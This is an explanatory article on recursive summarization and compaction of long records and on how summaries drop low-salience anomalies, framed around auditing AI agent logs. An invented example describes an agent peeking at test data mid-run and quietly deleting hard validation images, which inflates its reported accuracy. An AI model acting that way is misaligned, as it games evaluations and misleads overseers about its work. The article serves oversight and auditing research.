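# Recursive summarization of long records and the loss of low-salience anomalies

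## Long records, layered summaries and what an auditor looks for

Recursive summarization is a method for condensing texts that are too long to summarize in one go. A program cuts the text into parts, a language model summarizes each part, and the model then summarizes the summaries, repeating until one short text remains. People apply it to books, case files and the logs of AI agents, which are programs that work through a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions it requests. The *record* is the full source text or log before any summarizing. A summary hundreds of times shorter than its record must leave out nearly everything, and most readers want that. The omissions become a problem when a missing detail would have changed how a reader understood the rest.

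### Tokens, context windows and context rot

Language models process text in *tokens*, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studies machine-written summaries of 100 recent books, which average 190,000 tokens each.

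Agents' records can be as long or much longer. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of web-searching agents, failed runs average 65,100 tokens, three-quarters of which is raw tool output. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 records of agents developing scientific ideas. All but 17 exceed 64,000 tokens, and the longest reaches about 256,000. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents on cybersecurity puzzles, with 400 attempts and an allowance of 2.5 million tokens for each.

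A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at once. Instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's own output all count toward it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have windows of one million tokens. The version of GPT-4 available to Chang and colleagues in 2023 had room for about 8,000, so they had to cut their books into pieces. Many records now fit into a single window, and the reason for shortening them has partly shifted from capacity to reliability.

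Models tend to use long inputs less reliably than short ones, even when both contain the information they need. Researchers call this *context rot*, a name taken from *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which makes retrieval software. Chroma's team hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered, changing only the amount of irrelevant text around it. Performance fell with length across the 18 models, and fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike in meaning. Adding one near miss (a writing tip from a college professor, when the question asked about a college classmate) lowered it further. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* traces the effect to the design of the models, which relate every token to every other. A text of *n* tokens contains *n*² such pairs, and training data contains fewer long texts than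 short ones.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself is to blame, at least when the task is to look something up. The argument starts from the way a model divides its attention. Each token in the context gets a weight, which grows exponentially with its attention score, and the evidence keeps this fraction of the total:

$$\frac{w_E}{w_E + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

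Here *w_E* is the weight of the evidence, and the other weights belong to the *n* remaining tokens. If the evidence has a weight of 1 and each of a thousand unrelated tokens has a weight of 0.0001, the unrelated tokens add 0.1 to the denominator and the evidence gets 91% of the attention. If the only other tokens are three near-copies with the same weight as the evidence, it gets 25%.

Liu's measurements on five small open models are consistent with this. In one model, accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but statements in the same format as the evidence reduced it to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a competing answer to the question asked. The largest model has only 3 billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the results are only suggestive for large commercial models.

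Work on larger models gives it some support. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of abstract puzzles preceded by about 99,000 tokens of padding and 42.0% with about 791,000, a difference that chance could explain. Long inputs hurt performance more on other tasks. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models recalled a stated fact almost perfectly. But when they had to track balls under shuffled cups or orders in a simulated market, without writing code to help, they often did no better than naive guessing. One missed step in these tasks spoils the answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that in long web searches, four flagship models gave up, or offered unsure or wrong answers, well before their context windows were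 full.

An extra page of unrelated text probably does little harm to a current model's performance. Models have more trouble telling similar statements apart and keeping track of when things happened. Logs are full of similar statements, and the answer to an auditor's question often depends on the order of events.

### Three ways to shorten a record

```
Summary tree
  chunk 1 -> summary 1 \
  chunk 2 -> summary 2  > joint summary \
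  chunk 3 -> summary 3 /                 > final summary
  chunks 4, 5, 6 ... ->   joint summary /

Running summary
  chunk 1 -> summary
  summary + chunk 2 -> rewritten summary
  rewritten summary + chunk 3 -> rewritten again ...

Compaction
  agent works -> context nearly full -> short version replaces it
  -> agent works on from the short version -> nearly full again ...
```

Building a *summary tree* starts with dividing a record of length *L* into chunks of length *C*, where *C* is smaller than the context window. This gives *L*/*C* chunks, rounded up. The model summarizes each chunk without seeing the others. A program then joins neighbouring summaries into groups and the model summarizes each group, and these two steps repeat until one summary remains. Chang and colleagues call this hierarchical merging and adopted it from a 2021 experiment in which a specially trained GPT-3 summarized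 whole books.

To produce a *running summary*, the model summarizes the first chunk, then rewrites that summary to include the second chunk, then the third, and so on, compressing the text whenever it exceeds a set length. The model always has some account of what came before, which helps with a plot that jumps around in time. But it also rewrites material from the first chunk once for every chunk that follows.

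*Compaction* shortens an agent's context while the agent is still working. On every call, the agent sends the model its accumulated context of messages, replies and tool results. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent waits until this context nears a threshold, for example 95% of the window, and then replaces it with a summary or a selection of the original items. The full history usually stays in storage, but the agent no longer works from it, because going back to it on every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Each new compaction therefore builds on the output of the last, much as a running summary does.

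Developers sometimes compact before the context window is full. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives declining response quality in long conversations as one reason to compact, and *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to start compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

### The gist and the exception

All three schemes need a criterion for what to keep, and that depends on who will use the summary. Chang and colleagues had annotators mark every confusing passage in summaries written by GPT-4, and one type of error they list is including details that do not contribute to the main plot. That seems right for a novel, since someone who asks for a summary of one wants the story.

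An auditor starts with a conclusion, such as that the agent solved the task or that the model is 94% accurate, and checks whether anything in the record would overturn it. Dubois and colleagues mention a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages in the test environment displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated, and researchers noticed this only later. A fair summary of those logs would have covered the requests and the agents' responses, with no reason to mention a folder name in an error message. Yet that folder name affects how every score in the test should be interpreted.

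*Salience* is how important an item seems to the summarizer. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measures it by having models summarize the same text in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words and checking which questions about the text can still be answered from each summary. The sooner an item drops out as the summary shrinks, the lower its salience. An *anomaly* is an item that departs from the rest of the record and could change an auditor's verdict. An item's importance to an auditor depends on the conclusion being tested, so it can differ from the item's salience, which reflects the summarizer's preferences. When the models in that study summarized abstracts of clinical trials, they included the trial's topic even in 10 words. The trial's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, though a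 reader checking whether the treatment works would ask for them immediately.

A summary of a log that ends in a crash will probably mention the crash. It is more likely to miss a *low-salience anomaly*, which the record mentions briefly and does not mark as important. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Human auditors working from full logs guard against this by looking where an ordinary reader would not. Dubois and colleagues advise them to oversample rare but critical categories and to look closely at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

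### An invented training log

In an invented example, an AI agent trains 40 models to recognize a plant disease from photographs of leaves. Its log is 600,000 tokens long (roughly 450,000 words), an average of 15,000 tokens per model. This scale is modest by current standards. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent ran about 700 training experiments in two days. At the end of the invented log, the agent names its best model and gives that model's accuracy on the test data.

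Test data are examples that a researcher sets aside until the end. The models learn from training data, the researcher compares them on a separate validation set, and only the winner meets the test set, so that its score there is a fair estimate of how it will do on new photographs. But somewhere in the middle of the log, during the 23rd run, stands this line:

> Loaded the test split to compare the runs so far; will choose the best model once run 40 finishes.

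The line takes up 25 tokens, including its timestamp. It contains no error message or warning, and the agent never mentions the matter again. But it shows that the agent read the test data before choosing the best model, so the final score may be partly due to luck. Suppose each of the 40 models has a true accuracy of 80% and the test set contains 1,000 photographs. Chance alone would then spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 40 independent scores is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear to be right almost 83% of the time. Models tested on the same photographs share some of their mistakes, which makes the real inflation smaller. The auditor can find out how much smaller only by going back to the log and the code, and would have no reason to do that without knowing about the line.

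Now put the log through a summary tree.

| Pass | What goes in | What the model does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The record, 600,000 tokens | Summarizes 60 chunks of 10,000 tokens in 1,000 tokens each | 60 summaries, 60,000 tokens |
| 2 | 60 summaries in six groups of ten | Cuts each group from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 | Six summaries, 6,000 tokens |
| 3 | Six summaries | Merges them | One summary, 1,000 tokens |

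The three passes shrink the text by factors of ten, ten and six, 600 in all. A million-token window would hold the whole log, so the tree is optional here. But a single reading is difficult too, because dozens of other lines in the log describe the agent loading data and comparing runs, most of them on the validation set. These lines resemble the competing statements that caused the drop in performance in Liu's experiments.

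Several things can happen to the line as it passes through the layers of summaries. A summarizer may leave it out, which is an *omission*. Or it may write that the agent "compared the runs on held-out data", which is true but would not alarm a reader. Replacing a specific, qualified or conflicting detail with a general statement is *smoothing*. The summarizer may even write that the agent opened the test data only after making its choice. This is a *fabrication*, a statement that the record does not support (many writers call it hallucination). *Retention* is the share of chosen items still present after summarization, and an auditor of this log would choose one item.

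Copied word for word, the line would fill 2.5% of a 1,000-token summary at any level of the tree. If the final summary divided its space evenly over the record, the line would get a twenty-fourth of a token. The line or its meaning reaches the top only if the summarizer keeps it three times, first over other material in its own chunk, then over material from nine neighbouring summaries, and finally over material about all 40 models.

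## How a summary tree works and where it goes wrong

A summarizer's chances of keeping a line like the one in the 23rd run depend on what else is in its input and on what its developers trained it to prefer. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had to settle both points when they built the summary tree described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which Chang and colleagues later adapted. They summarized novels mainly to study how people can train a model on a task that takes too long for them to check. Their labelers, the people they paid to write and judge summaries, needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarize it. One of the small tasks in the tree took less than a fiftieth of that time.

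### From passages to a whole book

The summarizer was a version of GPT-3 with a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. It worked through a book as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter breaks or blank lines. The cutting rule is fixed, so no model decides what belongs together. An average book yields around 200 passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens.
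3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model condenses them into one summary of at most 192 tokens.
4. The model condenses the results in turn, up to eight at a time and with a limit of 384 tokens, until one summary remains. Most books need two rounds of this.

Each task shortens its input by a factor of five to ten, or somewhat less near the top. For a book of 120,000 tokens, the limits allow 25,600 tokens of passage summaries, about 3,800 tokens one level up, about 1,150 above that and 384 at the top. The final summary is then about 1/300 the length of the book.

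A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so at every level the model also receives as many of the immediately preceding summaries as fit in the window. Beside a 600-token passage there is room for about ten full-length summaries, which cover roughly the previous 6,000 tokens, or 15 pages. A model working on page 300 therefore has summaries of roughly pages 285 to 299, but receives nothing from the opening chapters or page 301. Wu and colleagues also found that randomly shifting where the text is cut was enough to change the final summaries considerably.

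### What the labelers judged

Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries the model had written for the same input. A second model was trained to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to produce summaries that the second model would score highly.

The labelers judged each summary only against its direct input, which was the book's text at the lowest level and the model's earlier summaries at every level above. If the summarizer drops a clue from a passage, the labeler one level up sees ten or so summaries without the clue and cannot fault the merged summary for omitting it. If one of those summaries contains a fabrication, the labeler has to treat it as fact, and a merged summary that corrected it would look inaccurate. The training also treated each task as a separate episode, so a passage summary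 earned no credit for a detail that proved useful higher in the tree.

Wu and colleagues liked the idea of having labelers judge each summary against the full section of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors, but the small context window was an obstacle, and the labelers' job would have been harder.

The labeling instructions also discouraged minor details. OpenAI told labelers to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence, and said under coverage that "gratuitously including small details is generally penalized". Higher in the tree, labelers could also reward summaries that described larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. This is sound advice for a novel, but a labeler who applied it to a 10,000-token stretch of a training log would have good reason to prefer the summary without the line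 about the test split.

Later versions of the method mostly skip this training. Chang and colleagues prompt a general-purpose model to summarize and merge. But the tree structure still limits the input to each step, and their merges use only summaries.

### Forty books from 2020

For the main test, the OpenAI team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and slightly more than 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries were clearly worse than the human ones. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

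Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the output of any individual task in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. Their labeling rule allows this, since every summary can be acceptable when compared with its input while the last one represents the book poorly.

In a further test, a separate model used the summaries to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. It received either the final summary (depth 0) or all the summaries one level below it (depth 1). Its answers were closer to the reference answers with the depth-1 summaries, scoring 21.0 against 18.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100. Some of the gain must come from length, because several summaries can hold more answers than a single summary can. But an earlier system that looked up passages in the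 original text had scored 32.0, so much of the information needed to answer the questions had probably been lost before depth 1.

The researchers then tried including the question in the prompt at every step of the tree. They checked 100 questions themselves and found correct answers to 29 in the resulting text, compared with 10 in ordinary final summaries. Another 8 were partly answerable from the question-guided text, compared with 12 from the ordinary summaries. The books were the same, so the ordinary tree must have discarded many of these answers because nothing indicated that anyone would want them. Guiding the summaries this way takes a lot of computation, because every new question requires running the whole tree again.

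### Errors from a local view

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". An error like this is hard to correct later because the next step receives the sentence about marriage without the original text, and a summary of a Jane Austen novel is more likely to include a proposal than a dance.

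Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only later. A novel might mention an open window in chapter 2 and explain its significance in chapter 30. The summarizer of chapter 2 can't include every detail that might matter, because it has to compress the text five- to tenfold. By the time the tree reaches chapter 30, the summary of chapter 2 is finished, and the procedure has no step for going back. The line in the invented training log is a similar clue, since it matters only because of a score that the agent reports hundreds of thousands of tokens later.

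Their remaining example is a theme that builds up slowly, such as love or resentment between two characters. Each sign of it is too minor for a chapter summary, even if the theme as a whole is prominent. The same kind of loss can happen in an audit. Suppose the agent in the invented log also deleted two or three hard-to-classify photographs from the validation set during every run, calling them unusable. No single deletion is important enough to include in a summary of 15,000 tokens of log. Over 40 runs the agent would have removed about 100 photographs, and every later accuracy figure would be too high.

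Larger chunks solve part of this problem. A current model can take in the whole chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* at once and would very likely get the dance right. But a clue and its explanation can be at opposite ends of the record, and the traces of a slow trend can be spread across all of it, so any cut may separate them.

Summarizers also fill gaps with information from their training data. When Wu and colleagues replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, their model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the main trilogy. In an audit, a summarizer may report that the test data was used last, as in most descriptions of machine learning in its training data, even where the log shows a different order.

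### Trees and running summaries compared

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce a summary tree and a running summary for each of their 100 books. Annotators, who were given the summaries but not the books, marked 840 confusing spots in the running summaries and 353 in the tree summaries. The researchers sorted these spots into eight types.

| Type of error | What the reader notices | Running summaries, errors per 100 sentences | Summary trees, errors per 100 sentences |
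|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | The same information comes twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | A detail adds nothing to the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
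| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | Wording is wrong or ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Trees did better than running summaries on everything except inconsistency. This is probably because updating a running summary is harder: the model has to decide in one step what to add, what to discard and whether to reorganize the rest. Running summaries improved when larger chunks reduced the number of updates. When chunks grew from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, the share of error-free sentences in Claude 2's running summaries rose from 78.6% to 90.9%, about the same as for trees (90.3%).

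The annotators preferred the tree's summary overall in 54% of cases and the running summary in 44%. For level of detail, they preferred the running summary by 83% to 11%. Someone looking for one particular item might therefore do better with the running summary, even though it is less readable. However, no one checked whether its additional details were accurate.

The table includes only omissions that leave a visible gap. In one example from the study, a mysterious man introduces the hero to a movement called Arrivalism, and the annotator asks who the man is. If the summary had left him out entirely, the annotator would have had nothing to ask about, and the sentence would have counted as free of errors. A missing anomaly also leaves no visible gap, so only someone who knows the record can notice it.

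### Checking claims against the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read for pleasure one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarized the books with the tree method, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, quoted evidence from the book, and commented on each summary as a whole.

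| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Claims judged faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |

The novels averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus read most of them whole and had few or no summaries to merge. That may have helped it, but large chunks alone were not enough to improve faithfulness. GPT-4 Turbo read the books in one or a few pieces and was no more faithful than GPT-4, which read them in dozens. GPT-4 Turbo also drew more complaints about omissions. Both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave too much space to the ending and too little to the beginning, Claude 3 Opus in at least a fifth of its summaries.

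Depending on the model, between 33% and 65% of summaries lacked key events, and between 17% and 38% lacked significant details about characters, events or objects. The true figures could be higher, because the readers wrote free comments and did not list everything that was missing. They were also thinking about the story, so they would not have considered it an omission if a summary left out an odd remark with no bearing on the plot. The study therefore doesn't measure how often such remarks survive.

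False claims were hard to disprove from any one passage. One summary included a scene in which a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. A reader rejected this because the confrontation never happens, which one can only know after reading the entire book. About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required some form of indirect reasoning to disprove.

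Models were poor at this checking in 2024. The researchers gave them 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of them unfaithful, and measured how well they spotted the unfaithful ones with an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of them and raises few false alarms. Claude 3 Opus scored 58 out of 100 when given the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 with the whole book and 25 with the five passages that a search engine ranked most relevant.

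Omissions outnumber false statements in legal texts as well. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, had eight small open models summarize 1,049 legal opinions, each in a single pass without a tree. The summaries omitted 28% to 47% of the facts in the important arguments and misstated 3% to 6%. Argument sentences make up less than 8% of the opinions but two-thirds of the human-written summaries. In scientific articles, where almost three-quarters of the text is argument, the best model covered nearly as much as the human summarizers (80% against 84%). In the legal opinions, it covered about 73%, compared with 98% for the human summarizers.

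Elaraby and Litman conclude that models have more difficulty when important content is thinly spread. Legal opinions and computer graphics papers also differ in other ways, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. Still, if 8% of a text is sparse, the line in the invented log is far sparser, since its 25 tokens are 0.004% of the record.

### Putting the source back into the merges

If merging goes wrong because the model can't see the original text, an obvious remedy is to show it some. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried this on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent novels, all longer than 100,000 tokens. They used two open models from the Llama 3.1 family and chunks of 8,000 tokens. Along with each chunk's summary, their program passes selected pieces of the chunk up the tree. It finds them in one of these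 ways:

- A small model trained for the purpose extracts key sentences.
- A search engine uses the summary as its query and retrieves the best-matching passages.
- The summarizer cites passages as it writes, and the program takes the ones it cites most.

The next merge then uses the passages either alongside the summaries or in place of them. Using both worked better. The researchers compared the facts in the final summaries of novels with those in expert-written summaries, again using an F1-type score. With the larger model, the plain tree scored 42.2. Adding the extracted sentences raised the score to 45.6, while replacing the summaries with them lowered it to 23.5. On the court documents, adding the sentences produced a smaller gain, from 48.2 to 49.7.

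The researchers also checked the claims for one novel by hand. They found that 59.1% of claims were correct with the plain tree, 72.7% with supporting sentences and 48.8% with sentences alone. One book is too small a sample for firm percentages, but the order matches the automatic comparison.

The summaries built from passages alone often included casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes, which is a flaw in a plot summary. Keeping such peripheral material could help an auditor, because a low-salience anomaly is likely to be there, but the method has no particular tendency to pick the details that matter.

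Supporting passages do little to recover an item that the first summary left out. The search engine looks for text resembling the summary, and the citations come from the summary. The extractor was trained on model-written summaries, so it favours the same content. At higher levels, the program chooses only among passages it selected lower down. This method would give the false marriage proposal a fair chance of correction, because a search for it should return the passage about the hand, perhaps including the dance. But if the summary of the 23rd run doesn't mention test data, a search based on that summary would return the line only by chance.

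### Trees built around a question

Some systems build summary trees as an index for answering questions. RAPTOR (2024) groups chunks by similarity of meaning instead of by position, summarizes each group, then groups and summarizes the summaries. It keeps the original chunks alongside all the summaries, and a search can return either, so it can still find an item missing from every summary.

RAPTOR builds its tree before anyone asks a question, whereas *DTCRS* (Luo, Jian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question. A model first drafts a table of contents for the document and decides whether the answer requires material from several sections. If it does, the model splits the question into smaller ones, and the program groups 500-token chunks around these and has each group summarized in up to 100 tokens. Otherwise, the program skips the tree and retrieves the five original chunks closest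 to the question.

Luo and colleagues tested the parts of this system on questions about scientific papers. Some questions are *extractive*, meaning the answer appears word for word in the text. Others are *abstractive*, meaning the reader has to compose the answer, often from several places. With GPT-4o-mini, building a tree for every question raised the score on abstractive questions from 13.0 to 22.9, compared with retrieving only original chunks, but slightly lowered the score on extractive questions, from 29.6 to 28.0.

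Trees slightly raised scores on yes/no questions in Luo and colleagues' tests, from 86.3 to 90.1 with one model and from 85.4 to 87.4 with another, although they conclude that trees bring no advantage for these questions either. The test contains 239 yes/no questions, so the larger gain amounts to about nine answers, which is weak evidence for or against an advantage. Letting the classifier decide when to build a tree gave the best overall result, 44.5 compared with 37.2 when a tree was built every time.

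A summary tree should help with abstractive questions such as "What did the agent try, and what worked?" The answer to a yes/no question such as "Did the agent open the test data before run 40 finished?" is in a single line. Even in the full system, about 75% of the items used as evidence for answers were original chunks. An auditor who knows what to ask can probably do without most of the tree. Building the tree around a question isn't possible for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask.

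### Book-length faithfulness in current models

Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3 Opus, and research on summarizing whole books lags behind them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries of famous books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, wrote from the text with summaries they wrote from memory. Language models acting as judges rated the text-based summaries higher overall, but for several works, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they often rated the ones from memory higher. Long or difficult texts were evidently still a challenge for these models. The result also suggests that tests on famous books can overstate how well a model summarizes, because its training data includes other people's accounts of those books but not of a new log.

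The leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer false claims about a novel than the 2024 models did. The size of the improvement is uncertain because no one appears to have repeated the *FABLES* check on the newer models at a similar scale. Researchers are still building tests for the problem, such as *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels.

Automatic scoring is cheaper than hiring readers, but it can be biased toward main points, just as the summarizers are. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write 6 to 12 questions about a document and count how many the summary answers. They instruct the model to "focus on key information, not trivial details". They then give the summarizer the unanswered questions as instructions for a revision, which raised coverage considerably where the first summary was poor. *Rate-distortion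 Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) includes separate scores for questions at higher and lower levels of detail, on texts averaging about 5,000 tokens.

For the invented log, a dozen questions about key information would probably cover the number of models, the winning design and its accuracy. A summary could contain all the answers, and get full marks for coverage, without mentioning the test split in the 23rd run.

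## How a summarizer chooses what to keep

Every summarizer has a length limit, so it needs a way to rank its input by importance. Older summarizers used measures that programmers wrote explicitly and anyone can inspect. Language models learn theirs in training, and researchers have to infer it from what the models keep and drop.

### Frequency and centrality

The earliest measure was repetition. *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), by Hans Peter Luhn of IBM, described a program that scored each word in an article by its frequency and distribution, used these scores to rate the sentences, and printed the highest-rated ones as an "Auto-Abstract". Luhn left out the most common words, such as "the", because every article contains them, and the rarest words, on the assumption that they add little to what an article is about. This scoring would not favor the line from the 23rd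 run, whose distinctive words hardly occur elsewhere in the log.

SumBasic, a later program that *Summarizing Dialogic Arguments from Social Media* (2017) uses for comparison, scores each sentence by the average probability of its words in the source. After choosing a sentence, it adjusts the probabilities to avoid repetition in the summary. Research on human summaries supports favoring frequent words, since people also tend to include what a source repeats.

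Other methods look for sentences that resemble many others. Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, connect every pair of sentences whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and then calculate a centrality score *p* for each sentence *u*:

$$p(u) = \sum_{v} \frac{p(v)}{\deg(v)}$$

The sum runs over all sentences *v* connected to *u*, and deg(*v*) is the number of connections *v* has. The formula divides each sentence's score equally among the sentences it resembles, so a connection to a central sentence adds more to a sentence's score than a connection to an obscure one.

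Similarity depends on shared words, and rarer words get more weight. A word found in *n* of *N* documents has the weight log(*N*/*n*), which is 0 for a word in every document and about 4.6 for a word in 10 out of 1,000. A rare word raises the similarity of two sentences only if both contain it. If only one sentence contains the word, the word makes that sentence less similar to all the others.

Erkan and Radev illustrate the method with 11 sentences from news reports about weapons inspections in Iraq in 1998. The best-connected sentence reports that Iraq refuses to resume cooperation, and at the lowest threshold it resembles eight of the other ten. Two sentences each resemble only one other. One of them begins with "Nevertheless" and reports that the Russian foreign minister, who opposed air strikes, still wanted Iraq to work with the inspectors. The method ranks this qualification near the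 bottom because it uses different words from the main story.

The designers wanted this behaviour. They discuss a collection in which one document has strayed from the topic, and write that none of that document's sentences belong in a general summary. But an auditor might be reading the collection to find that document.

A sentence's place in the argument matters as well as how often its words occur. *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization by Human Memory Simulation* (2021) simulates a reader who holds ideas in a tree, with details attached to the ideas they elaborate. On biomedical articles, rules based on an idea's place in this tree selected content better than word counts did. A remark with few links to the current topic would score poorly under either approach.

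A language model's summary can serve as the centre of a group of texts, even though the model doesn't calculate centrality. Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, sorted short texts into groups with a standard algorithm that compares texts with group averages. Occasionally replacing the averages with model-written summaries usually improved the sorting slightly. For one collection of banking questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. The prompt asked for something that represented the whole group, so the result shows only that models can write a typical member when asked.

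### Relevance and surprise

Repetition and centrality are only correlated with importance. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, proposes a definition of importance itself. Peyrard divides a text into *semantic units*, the smallest pieces of information in it, and gives each unit ω a probability, which can be its share of the text. There is one distribution over these units for the source (*P_D*), one for the summary (*P_S*) and one for what the reader already knows or expects (*P_K*).

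A summary has high *redundancy* if it spends its space on a few units again and again. Peyrard measures this with entropy *H*, which reaches its maximum when a summary spreads its space evenly over different units:

$$Red(S) = H_{max} - H(S), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_{\omega} P_S(\omega)\log P_S(\omega)$$

*Relevance* is high if the summary consists of units that are common in the source:

$$Rel(S,D) = \sum_{\omega} P_S(\omega)\log P_D(\omega)$$

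*Informativeness* is high if it consists of units that the reader did not expect:

$$Inf(S,K) = -\sum_{\omega} P_S(\omega)\log P_K(\omega)$$

Most of the older methods are ways of estimating relevance. Peyrard adds informativeness and derives the importance of a single unit from a few requirements, such as that of two equally frequent units the less expected one should matter more:

$$\text{importance}(\omega) = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{d^{\alpha}}{k^{\beta}}$$

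*d* is the unit's probability in the source, and *k* is its probability in the reader's expectations. The exponents α and β set how much relevance and informativeness count, and *C* scales the results so that they add to 1.

This formula can rank an anomaly highest. Suppose comparisons on the validation set make up 4% of the invented training log, as the reader expected. With both exponents set to 1, their importance before scaling is 0.04/0.04 = 1. The line about the test split makes up 0.004% of the log, but a reader who trusts the agent might have expected such lines to make up only 0.0001%, which gives this one an importance of 40. An ideal summarizer for this reader would keep it, even though the comparisons take up a thousand times as much of the log.

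The ranking changes if relevance counts for more. With α = 2, the comparisons score 0.04 and the line scores 0.0016. The ranking also depends on whose expectations *k* describes. An auditor who has caught many agents looking at test data might expect lines like this one to have a share of 0.01%. With α back at 1, the line's importance would then fall to 0.4, although this auditor wants to know about it as much as anyone.

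Surprise is therefore an imperfect measure of importance, since a misspelled file name may be as unexpected as a look at the test data. Peyrard's theory can account for this if *k* is set artificially low for units that a particular reader cares about, but someone has to name those units in advance.

Peyrard tested the theory on summaries that human assessors had graded in 2008 and 2009, using single words as a rough stand-in for semantic units. In one task, the summaries were for a reader who had already seen ten earlier articles, so the words in those articles could represent what the reader expected. The correlation with the human grades (Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical ranking) was 0.192 for relevance alone, 0.086 for informativeness alone and 0.211 for the full formula. The grades were evidently more closely related to relevance than to surprise, though none of the correlations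 is strong.

Graves, Ning and Basu (2019), in *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results*, keep importance and probability apart. Their example is a weather report that lists high winds, a high UV index, heavy rain, low visibility and a typhoon. A summary can leave out the wind, rain and poor visibility, because a typhoon implies them, but it has to mention the UV index. Smog may be less likely than a typhoon, yet if both occur, the typhoon is more essential to report. In their model, each conclusion *W* that is true of a report *x* has a weight *u*, and a summary *y* causes this loss:

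$$\sum_{W} u(x,W)\,\bigl(1 - P(W \mid y)\bigr)$$

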